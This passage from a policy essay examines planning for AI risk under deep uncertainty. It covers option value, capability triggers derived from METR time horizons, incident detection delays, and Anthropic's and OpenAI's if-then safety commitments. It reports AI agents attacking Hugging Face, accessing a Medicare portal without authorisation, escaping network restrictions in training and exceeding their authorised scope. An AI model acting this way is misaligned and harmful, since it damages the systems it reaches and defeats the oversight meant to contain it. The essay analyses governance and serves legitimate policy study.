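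A second reply is that nobody can assign probabilities to possibilities they have not thought of. A Bayesian might reserve 10 per cent for "something else", but she then has to score each programme in a future that no one can describe. Those scores could differ by as much as 10 points, which would shift the gap between the expected scores by 1 point, far more than the 0.3 that separates the emergency effort from the split. She could assume that the unknown scores are equal, which is reasonable for two similar programmes. But a programme that keeps money in reserve will probably cope better with surprises than one that has spent everything.

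The third and strongest reply, which RAND's definition also provides as an answer to Knight, is that a group may have no single guess. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 100, so it is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 10 per cent. One ministry puts the chance at 1 per cent and another at 30. The average, 15.5 per cent, favours buying, but the sceptical ministry would still expect to pay 10 for an expected benefit of 1. The tournament's experts and superforecasters could not persuade each other in months, so two ministries may not manage it before a budget deadline.

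People who have to act can assign probabilities, as the Bayesian objection holds, but those probabilities may not settle a decision among people who disagree. The word "deep" is a useful warning that the answer may depend on whose model, odds or values the planners adopt, and that they should check whether they would make the same choice under different ones.

### Where forecasts are enough

| Question | Current level | Suitable method | Evidence that could move it |
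|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power a year ahead | Clear enough | Forecast | A war or trade ban that stops chip supplies |
| Spending and benchmark scores | Range | Forecast with wide limits and frequent updates | Several years of accurate forecasts |
| Date of AGI | Deep | Robust plans that work if it comes early or late | Agreement on a definition and a model |
| Whether AI research feeds on itself | Deep | Adaptive plans that watch the rate of progress | Comparable data from several developers |
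| How hard alignment is | Deep | Hedges against the worst case | Methods that keep working on much more capable models |
| Attack and defence | Deep overall, a range in single industries | Funding for defence, with forecasts for each industry | Records of real attacks and repairs |
| Which outcomes are good | Deep disagreement over values | Comparing plans under several sets of values | Negotiation and public debate |

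Courtney and colleagues expect true ambiguity to fade. By the time they wrote, Russia had become stable enough that most industries could estimate a range of outcomes for investing there. Uncertainty can also grow. Federal Express created new uncertainty when it entered the stable business of delivering parcels. It faced a wide range of possible demand, and United Parcel Service had to decide whether to copy it. A company that found a much cheaper way to train AI could likewise make forecasts of computing power more uncertain.

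New evidence can also make one group more certain while the field grows more divided. METR's report convinced the AI Futures forecasters that 2027 was likely, but OpenAI's figures, published days later, gave sceptics a reason to doubt it. Planners should therefore regularly reassess where these questions fall on the scale. Courtney and colleagues advise companies facing true ambiguity to review their options at least every six months, but the AI Futures forecasters changed their minds in less than three.

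## Whether an adaptive plan can react in time

Frequent reviews help only if planners still have time to act on what they learn. Economists can calculate both the value of waiting for better information and the latest moment at which a warning is still useful.

### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. An owner who waits can still build later, but building destroys the wilderness permanently. If people will learn more about the land's value in the meantime, a calculation that ignores this learning overstates the value of building now. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect". The benefit of keeping the choice open is called option value.

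Suppose a government has to decide whether a developer may publish an AI model, which can't be undone because anyone can copy it. There is a 70 per cent chance that the model is safe and will bring 10 points of benefit a year for two years. Otherwise it is dangerous and will do 30 points of harm. Publishing now is worth 5 points on average (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30) and a permanent ban is worth nothing, so if these were the only options, allowing publication would be the better choice. But if testers can find out within a year whether the model is safe, the government can wait and allow publication only if it is. Waiting loses the first year's benefit but is still worth 7 points on average (0.7 × 10).

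If the testers catch a share *c* of dangerous models and never judge a safe one to be dangerous, waiting is worth 7 − 9(1 − *c*) points. That is better than publishing at once only if they catch at least 78 per cent of dangerous models.

Delay can also cause irreversible losses. If there is an epidemic and a safe model would bring 15 points in the first year and 5 in the second, publishing now is still worth 5 points, but waiting is worth only 3.5. Waiting is worth less because a cure in the second year can't help people who died in the first. Arrow and Fisher's argument favours delay when only acting is irreversible. When waiting also causes a permanent loss, planners have to compare the two losses. People who expect a rival to seize lasting control during a pause will see the choice that way.

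### A lake with an unknown threshold

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, studied a town beside a clear lake. The town gains from development, which adds phosphorus to the water. Above some unknown concentration, the lake turns murky, perhaps permanently.

*Lab 4* (2025), a university exercise from ENGS 199.20, restates an existing model of a lake polluted by a town. Each year the lake keeps 20 per cent of its phosphorus, receives about 0.1 units from nature, and takes in whatever the town adds. Once its phosphorus passes a threshold, the lake also recycles another 0.25 units a year. The town gains 1 point for each unit it adds and loses 10 points for each year the lake is murky.

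If the town stopped polluting a murky lake, the concentration would settle at about 0.44 (0.35 ÷ 0.8). The lake would recover if its threshold were 0.9, but not if it were 0.3. The town doesn't know the threshold, so it doesn't know whether a mistake would be reversible.

Evidence from nearby lakes suggests a threshold of about 0.8. The strategy with the highest expected score on that evidence is adaptive. It starts by adding 0.31 units of pollution a year, raises the amount by at most 0.027 a year, and adjusts as the town learns more. But if the threshold is 0.3, the first year's pollution takes the lake from 0.125 to about 0.435. The town's readings become precise only when the lake gets close to the threshold, so in this case the lake crosses it before the town has learned anything.

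A cautious strategy starts at about 0.01 units and keeps a larger safety margin. The exercise calculated these average scores over 100 years:

| Strategy | Threshold is 0.3 | Threshold is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best on current evidence | −311 | 15 |
| Cautious | −17 | 7 |

The first strategy has a regret of 293 if the lake is fragile, while the cautious one has a regret of 8 if the lake is sturdy. Between these two, the town should choose the first only if it thinks a sturdy lake is at least 37 times as likely as a fragile one. The instructor could not fully reproduce the original results, so these figures illustrate the study but do not come from it.

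Lempert and Collins compared maximising the expected score, following the precautionary principle, and choosing a robust strategy. They tried three versions of robustness: giving up some performance to depend less on assumptions, doing acceptably in a wide range of futures, and keeping options open. All three led to similar strategies. On the exercise's measure, the strategy with the highest expected score does best when the town is nearly certain of its evidence, and avoiding the worst case does best when the town has no confidence in that evidence. Compromises can do best in between, but only if somebody has thought of them. Lempert and Collins concluded that robust strategies may be preferable when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough different options.

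They also thought robust methods kept the spirit of the precautionary principle while fixing some of its faults. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) explains that, under the principle in the 1992 climate convention, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. A town council following this principle would still need to know how much pollution to allow.

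Later work on the lake supports the criticism of relying on a best estimate. In *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, Singh, Reed and Keller (2015) found that the strategy with the highest expected score performed far worse once they allowed for deep uncertainty. Peterson, Carpenter and Brock had earlier found, in a study listed in Uncertain Futures' *The Lake Problem*, that people who maximise their expected score can make the lake collapse periodically. Carpenter has argued that ignorance can be a reason for precaution, reversible actions and institutions that learn.

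The lake is a toy model, and its exact scores have no bearing on AI. But it shows that an adaptive plan can fail on its first step if that step is large compared with the distance to the threshold. For AI, the step is the difference between one model and the next.

### Where the trigger has to sit

The flood planners' trigger, described earlier, works by subtraction because the sea rises by a similar amount each year. AI's measured abilities have tended to multiply instead. If a capability doubles every *T* months, then over a response time of *L* months it doubles *L*/*T* times. For the response to be ready when the capability reaches a dangerous level *D*, work has to start at

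trigger = *D* × 2^(−*L*/*T*)

The response time covers the whole lead time, including the weeks it takes to notice the signal and the months it takes to agree on what to do.

METR's time horizons give one estimate of *T*. An AI's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019 (which it rounds to seven months), every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The table shows the trigger level as a share of the dangerous level.

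| Doubling time | Response takes 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 91% | 74% | 55% | 30% |
| 4 months | 84% | 59% | 35% | 13% (one eighth) |
| 89 days | 79% | 49% | 24% | 6% (one seventeenth) |

If AI ability doubles every 89 days, a government that needs a year to respond would have to act when AI had only a seventeenth of the ability it feared. Many officials would find it hard to take the danger seriously at that point.

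The harm from misjudging the doubling time depends on the direction of the error. Suppose a government needs a year to respond and plans for a doubling time of seven months, but the true figure is 89 days. AI would then go from the trigger to the dangerous level in five months, and the response would arrive seven months late, when AI was at about five times that level. If the government plans for 89 days and the true figure is seven months, its safeguards are ready about 17 months before anyone needs them. Under the minimax regret rule, the government would plan for the shorter doubling time unless 17 months of unused safeguards would be worse than seven months without protection.

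### How well anyone can measure progress

The doubling time holds up fairly well. METR treated human completion times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in them, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A change of that size would put the last trigger in the table between about 4 and 7.5 per cent. The choice of starting year matters more, moving the trigger from about 6 to nearly 30 per cent.

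To tell whether a trigger has been reached, officials also need to know AI's current level, which is much less certain. Suppose they decide that AI is dangerous when it can complete half of the software tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. If the response takes a year, the triggers for the three doubling times would be about 51, 21 and 10 hours. In March 2026, the best model METR had measured, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95 per cent interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains all three triggers. Even at the fastest doubling time, AI would take more than ten months to progress from the bottom of that interval to the top.

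The estimate also depends on a few tasks. METR (2026) recalculated it without the tasks whose details are public, in case models had seen them. The horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7, below the lowest of the three triggers. Nearly all of the difference came from five tasks about AI research. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on them, and METR suspected that the model was just good at that kind of work. An official deciding whether to start a year-long response would have been relying on those five tasks.

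METR considers the mix of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction, which equals a whole doubling time. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it expected to take eight hours or more. Since May, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and two of the three triggers in the example were above that limit. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

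A horizon is an imperfect guide to danger. One of the original study's main authors explains, in a list of caveats published by METR (2026), that doubling the horizon does not double how much work AI can automate. Horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. A government worried about biological weapons would need a separate measure, with its own doubling time.

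The success rate matters too, because an attacker who succeeds one time in five and can try five times has about a two in three chance of getting through at least once. METR's curve for Opus 4.6 puts the 80 per cent horizon at roughly a tenth of the 50 per cent horizon, and because the curve is symmetrical, the 20 per cent horizon would be about ten times as long as the 50 per cent one. The danger from such an attacker would therefore arrive more than three doublings earlier than the 50 per cent horizon suggests. This is a rough extrapolation, because METR fits the curve with only two parameters.

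### How long detection took in 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. On 18 June, another developer's AI agents accessed a portal for Medicare, a US public health insurance program. The developer learned of this in August, six to eleven weeks later, and told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access.

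If AI's ability doubles every 89 days, it grows by about 7 per cent in nine days and nearly doubles in twelve weeks. If a government with a year-long response learned of a problem as late as it learned of the portal, almost a quarter of that year would pass before anyone could begin responding.

Two cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and they probably understate it because undiscovered incidents are missing from the record. The difference between their delays makes sense if detection depends on someone looking. A company under attack has a strong reason to find out who is responsible, while access that breaks nothing may go unnoticed for months.

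Crossing a capability threshold is harder to detect than an attack, because it has no victim. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models' catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, so if METR is right, more than 16 weeks passed before the public heard that the threshold might have been crossed. METR needed private data to make this judgment.

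Ordinary testing is faster, but METR says that a time horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks and that publication can come much later. METR doesn't promise to test every important model, and its page lists several without a published horizon, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

### The case that warnings will come too late

People who expect a sudden takeoff, a very fast rise to AI far beyond human ability, think doubling times will shrink as AI takes over AI research. Suppose a government sees a four-month doubling time and sets its trigger three doublings below the dangerous level, to leave itself twelve months to respond. If each doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, those three doublings take less than ten months. The response arrives more than two months late, with AI at over twice the dangerous level. METR cautions that forecasts are extremely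 sensitive to this kind of acceleration. Changing one assumption about it in the AI Futures Project's model moves the predicted arrival of the first AI able to do a programmer's job from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for choosing between the assumptions.

AI abilities also increase in steps. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from about 5 hours for the older model to about 12 for the newer one, though some of that may be noise. If the horizon doubles every 89 days and a response takes three months, the trigger has to be set at 49 per cent of the dangerous level. A single step of that size could take AI from just below the trigger to past the dangerous level.

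Outsiders may not see a sudden acceleration in AI development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that the models behind the company's recent acceleration were unreleased, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration shows up only when internal models are included. A government that tracked only public models would have set its triggers for the slower rate.

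Secrecy may be hard to avoid. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that redacting so much of METR's evidence made the work harder to check, but defended the decision because explaining the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If he is right, publishing a detailed signal could shorten the time left to respond to it. His argument applies much better to the causes of the speed-up than to its rate, which METR did publish.

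Barnett and Scher argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that competition makes developers less likely to notice danger, because racing leaves less time for caution and alignment research. The first sign of danger may be a disaster. Smith and colleagues report that players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once a rogue AI had spread as widely as it had in the scenario.

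### The case that warnings will come in time

Defenders of adaptive plans can point out that change inside AI laboratories has so far been measurable from month to month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents completed 23 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March 2026 and 46 per cent in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Progress was also uneven across types of work, with agents succeeding 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for running finished models. A company that publishes figures like these every few months gives outsiders some warning before agents can do the whole job.

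The same figures are less reassuring about speed. By October, the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. If the tasks are comparable, the length of task they completed at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth at 80 per cent reliability. Both can be true. The slower growth matters more if the danger is a company replacing its researchers, which requires reliable agents, and the faster growth matters more if the danger is an attacker, who can accept many failures.

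The incidents of 2026 give adaptive planning some support because, although they were alarming, people had time to investigate them and prepare for worse. Such warnings help only if serious failures resemble the minor ones that come first. Engineers who study an agent that broke out of a test environment learn about breakouts, but they learn much less about a model that cooperates for a year and then stops.

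The strongest argument that an adaptive plan can react in time is that planners can shorten the response. They can't do much about the doubling time, but a government that already has inspectors, legal powers and a tested way to halt an AI project might respond in a month instead of a year. Even at an 89-day doubling time, it could then set its trigger at 79 per cent of the dangerous level instead of 6 per cent, when the evidence would be much clearer and the risk of a false alarm lower. The government would have to pay for these preparations before any signal arrived, so an adaptive plan for fast-moving AI can't consist mainly of waiting.

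Even a one-month response would be too slow if a single new model tripled the relevant ability, and it would not help if nobody detected the signal.

### What would separate the two cases

Each side expects different things to happen over the next few years, and governments and developers could record most of them.

| Evidence | Expected if warnings come too late | Expected if they come in time |
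|---|---|---|
| Time taken by each doubling, with unreleased models included | It shrinks over several generations | It stays about the same or grows |
| Developers' written forecasts of each new model's abilities | Results often land outside the forecast range | Results mostly land inside it |
| What came before each serious incident | Nothing similar | Milder incidents of the same kind |
| Time between an incident and its discovery | Weeks or months | Days |
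| Unannounced drills to halt a project | They take months or fail | They take hours or days |

Forecasts of new models have a mixed record as a test. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. On 5 March, after Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, she wrote that her forecasts already seemed much too conservative. The horizon was still below her median, so the surprise was how fast it had grown, which even a forecaster who worked at METR had underestimated.

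The evidence on doubling times may come too late to use. In the example above, the dangerous level was reached in less than ten months when doubling times shrank and in twelve when they stayed constant. A measurement that is wrong by a factor of two shifts the estimated date by one doubling time, up to four months here, which would hide the difference. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than single measurements, so results from several developers on the same tests would give better evidence. OpenAI wants a legal requirement to publish such indicators.

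If developers had to log when each incident happened, when they discovered it and when they told the government, a regulator could calculate the usual delay within a year. The regulator could also order an unannounced halt at one data centre and time how long it took. A delay of three days would justify a high trigger, but with a delay of six months the regulator would have to act at about a quarter of the dangerous level, assuming the fastest doubling time.

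## Whether institutions act when the agreed signal arrives

Measuring a signal early helps only if someone then takes the difficult step they promised. AI developers have made such promises since 2023, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both reached or came near the limits they had set for themselves.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR in 2023, describes it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). It is the nearest thing in AI to an adaptive plan with triggers, and it has four parts:

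- A capability threshold, such as a model that could give a determined person without expert training a better than 10 per cent chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction.
- A test of whether the model is near the threshold. The real task would be too dangerous to try, so developers set easier ones, and a model that fails those is unlikely to manage the real one.
- A required safeguard. In this case, users must be unable to get such advice from the model, and terrorists must be unable to steal it.
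- A promise to hold the model back, and if necessary to pause development, until the safeguard is ready.

The pause protects against mistakes about lead time. If a company starts work on a safeguard six months too late, it can still avoid having an unprotected model by pausing for six months.

Karnofsky pointed out that people who think the danger is close and people who think it is decades away can both accept such a commitment. That makes agreement easier, but some sign because they expect never to have to act on it. He also warned that voluntary commitments would not, in the long run, stop companies from racing for large commercial opportunities. He thought the system would eventually need qualified outside auditors and regulation.

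### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It committed to pause the scaling of its models whenever scaling outpaced its ability to meet the safety measures for the next level. When it announced the policy, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in such a case. In a footnote to the policy, it said that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own.

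The company loosened several rules over the next two years. In October 2024 it extended the time between full evaluations from three months to six, after missing a deadline by three days. It also dropped a fixed safety margin between its tests and its thresholds, having admitted that it could not measure the margin with confidence. The original policy had allowed it to relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2024 version also let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

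The trigger did work once, in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer show that its newest model was unlikely to help amateurs make biological weapons. In response, the company activated its ASL-3 protections, which included separate AI models, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests and answers. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, thinks the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without the policy. The protections were difficult but manageable, and did not require anyone to stop training.

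The higher levels would have required far more demanding safeguards. Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), ended that commitment. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the demanding safeguards are in the second category. It kept its existing protections and promised a public report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals on which it grades itself.

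An appendix still commits Anthropic to pause in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it has contained the risk as well as they have. Neither promise applies if a reckless competitor is level with Anthropic, which is when the competitive pressure not to stop is strongest.

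### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", unable to show that biological risks were either low or high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness. Third, the company could not meet the highest requirements alone. RAND describes the top level of security for AI models as "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider, reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

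Karnofsky led the rewrite and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to meet the requirements in that time without slowing down drastically, perhaps for years. Declaring that a threshold had been crossed would have been extremely damaging, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments, but he has a point that when crossing a threshold would be so damaging, the pressure to avoid it distorts the assessment of whether it has been crossed.

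Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some decided no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. A commenter on Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it could not. The complaint is still serious, because people may have trusted or joined the company based on that impression.

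Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its version of an if-then commitment. Under the first version, according to the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI would stop developing a model that it still rated Critical after adding safeguards. Under the 2025 revision, the company was to halt development until it had specified safeguards suitable for a Critical model. It could also adjust its requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards.

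On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached its Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI declared that the model had reached the threshold. It began a limited rollout on 3 September, 27 days after the first statement. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities.

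OpenAI also stopped work for other reasons. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September an agent in training got round network restrictions, and OpenAI announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

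| Action | Agreed in advance | Decided at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Rating Astra as Critical | The threshold and the need for stronger safeguards | How much evidence was enough |
| Limited rollout | A rule that release requires sufficient safeguards | Which customers got which abilities |
| Pauses in August and September | Little, since incidents prompted them | Their scope, length and conditions for ending |
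| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | A general power to withhold a model | Which test results were bad enough |

OpenAI therefore made its most expensive decisions more in response to incidents than to thresholds. This is good evidence that a leading company will stop when its own systems have visibly misbehaved, but weak evidence that it would stop because of a test score. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, although its new policy did not require it to. OpenAI's November proposal for shared industry limits would replace some of these improvised decisions with ones agreed in advance.

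### Why the promised action may not follow

A company has more reason to deny that it has reached a threshold when admitting it would cost more. In an invented example, a company thinks there is an even chance that its new model has crossed the threshold. Admitting it would mean a pause that costs 100. If the company denies it and is wrong, outsiders find out one time in five, and the company loses 150 in fines and trust. Denial therefore costs 15 on average (0.5 × 0.2 × 150), compared with 100 for admission, so the company has a strong reason to deny it.

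Better detection alone would not be enough. Even if outsiders always found out, denial would cost the company 75, still less than the pause, so the penalty would also have to exceed 200. The other remedy is to make admitting less costly. If an admission cost only 10, for a public report and some bad press, the company would do better to admit even at the present rate of detection.

Version 3.0 follows the second course. Anthropic can now report a high level of risk without having to stop, so it has less reason to slant the evidence. But an honest report protects people only if a government or a customer acts on it.

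Competition gives a company more to lose from pausing, and Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. Ambiguous tests also make it easier to defend denying that the agreed signal has arrived. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

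The company can also change the rule. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, but the trust cannot veto the changes.

### Outside enforcement

Outside evaluators already have some access. The news agency ANI reported that in September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, though the trust can also request one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a release.

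American law mostly requires disclosure. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can still weaken its framework, but if the change is material, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and three other companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. It includes an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

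The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has allowed it to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models, and require a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with California's $1 million. But the Act may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, and much of the risk that worries strategists arises before release.

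A law can also become outdated. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) call for rules that bind companies but that governments can revise as knowledge improves. They criticised the EU AI Act for setting a fixed computing-power threshold with no way to update it, although the final text does let the Commission amend the threshold. Someone other than the company can therefore revise the rule. But governments also retreat, as the EU did in July 2026 when it postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

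### Telling revision from escape

Adaptive planners want people to change rules as evidence arrives, as the Environment Agency did when it brought forward the date for raising London's defences. A company escaping a commitment will describe its change the same way. One way to tell the two apart is to apply both the old and new rules to the company's current models and publish the results. If both give the same answer, the change has reduced protection only a little so far. If only the old rule requires action, the company should have to show that the danger is smaller than it thought or that another safeguard covers it. Competition and politics may be good reasons to give up a commitment, but they are not evidence that the commitment was unnecessary.

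The timing also matters, since a change is more suspicious when the old rule is about to apply. Four of Anthropic's changes come out differently:

| Change | Reason | Timing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024: early signs that a model can replicate itself no longer require ASL-3 | Anthropic judged that such abilities did not need those safeguards | No sign that a crossing was close | Revision |
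| May 2025: ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | The main danger was many people misusing the model, not theft | The month ASL-3 took effect | Plausible, but it needed an outside check |
| February 2026: no general promise to pause | Rivals, politics and unachievable safeguards | Two weeks after Anthropic said one threshold was becoming hard to rule out | Escape, openly declared |
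| July 2026: AI research counts as dramatically faster only if overall progress speeds up | Steady progress might simply continue | METR later thought a crossing of the early warning threshold plausible | Unsettled |

Anthropic's defenders could say that the February change was adaptive too. The original policy relied on rivals and governments following Anthropic's example, and planners should change a plan when an assumption it depends on fails. But the 2024 version already had a clause for that case, covering rivals who passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In version 3.0 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals pressed ahead, "has not yet arisen". It therefore removed the promise before it needed the clause. Karnofsky argues that a last-minute change would have sent a worse message, and that the old rule was already distorting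 the company's work. Those are fair reasons to change the rule early, but they do not show that the models had become less dangerous.

The test should not treat every old rule as correct. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes acting as if developers had written commitments in 2020, and argues that AI has already done, or nearly done, things that would have triggered a pause, such as behaving deceptively. Some of those triggers may have been badly chosen, because people in 2020 could not know which early signs would prove manageable. A company that thinks an old rule was badly chosen can publish the result of applying it and explain why it no longer trusts the rule. California already requires the explanation, so legislators would only have to require the result as well.

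## Whether these methods improve decisions

A company can act on every trigger in its plan and still do badly if the plan is poor. To find out whether these methods help planners decide better, researchers have run experiments on people, applied two methods to the same problem, and reviewed how organisations have used the methods. Most have measured whether the methods change decisions, which is easier than measuring whether the decisions are better.

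### Experiments with scenarios

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery that had several objectives and a very uncertain future. Everyone used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore many options, but it showed forecasts to one group and scenarios to the other. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often. Gong and colleagues think this was mainly because scenarios drew people's attention to the worst futures.

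The researchers started from the idea that scenarios help people design additional and adaptive options, according to Columbia University's project page *Subaward*. The result suggests that scenarios affected which option people picked more than which ones they looked at, though the tool may have hidden a difference by encouraging both groups to explore.

A robust strategy is not always the better choice. For the government that had money for one AI programme, splitting the money was robust, but funding the standards body scored better on average if fast progress was unlikely. Researchers can decide in advance which strategy is "right" in a laboratory experiment, as planned in Columbia University's *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, but an official making a real decision has no such answer to check.

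Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied experts giving real advice. Three American transport agencies each held a one-day workshop on which roads, railways, ports and other projects to invest in over the next 30 years. The agencies invited company executives, owners of freight firms and government planners. Each expert answered a questionnaire, spent the morning in a group working on one randomly assigned scenario, and answered it again. In the afternoon, the groups compared their conclusions across all the scenarios, and the experts answered a final time.

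At one workshop, held at an ocean port, 71 per cent of the experts' judgements changed after the morning session. The changes tended to follow the scenario:

- When a group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63 per cent of the changed judgements became more favourable.
- When a group had found an investment wasteful, 69 per cent became less favourable.
- Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 37 per cent of their judgements, compared with 76 per cent for the others.

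Average confidence hardly changed, from 81.1 per cent before the workshop to 81.4 per cent after it. In one earlier experiment, business students became less sure of their forecasts after using scenarios, while in another, psychology students became surer.

The morning result is a reason for caution as well as encouragement. An expert assigned a different scenario might well have changed her mind in the opposite direction. Players in RAND's AI exercises work through one scenario in each session, so they may come away too enthusiastic about whatever would have helped in that crisis.

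Before and after another workshop, 27 experts chose between more and less flexible ways to invest in 13 types of infrastructure. The share of answers favouring the least flexible approach, committing to specific projects, fell from 65 to 50 per cent, while the share favouring one of the more flexible approaches rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

This finding comes closest to what adaptive planners hope for, but it is fairly weak evidence. The agencies needed everyone's advice, so there was no control group, and nobody knows how many experts would have changed their answers after a day of ordinary discussion. The statistical test also treated the 351 answers as independent, although each expert gave 13 of them. Phadnis and colleagues add that the experts were not accountable for their recommendations and used the scenarios only once, whereas a company like Shell uses them continually.

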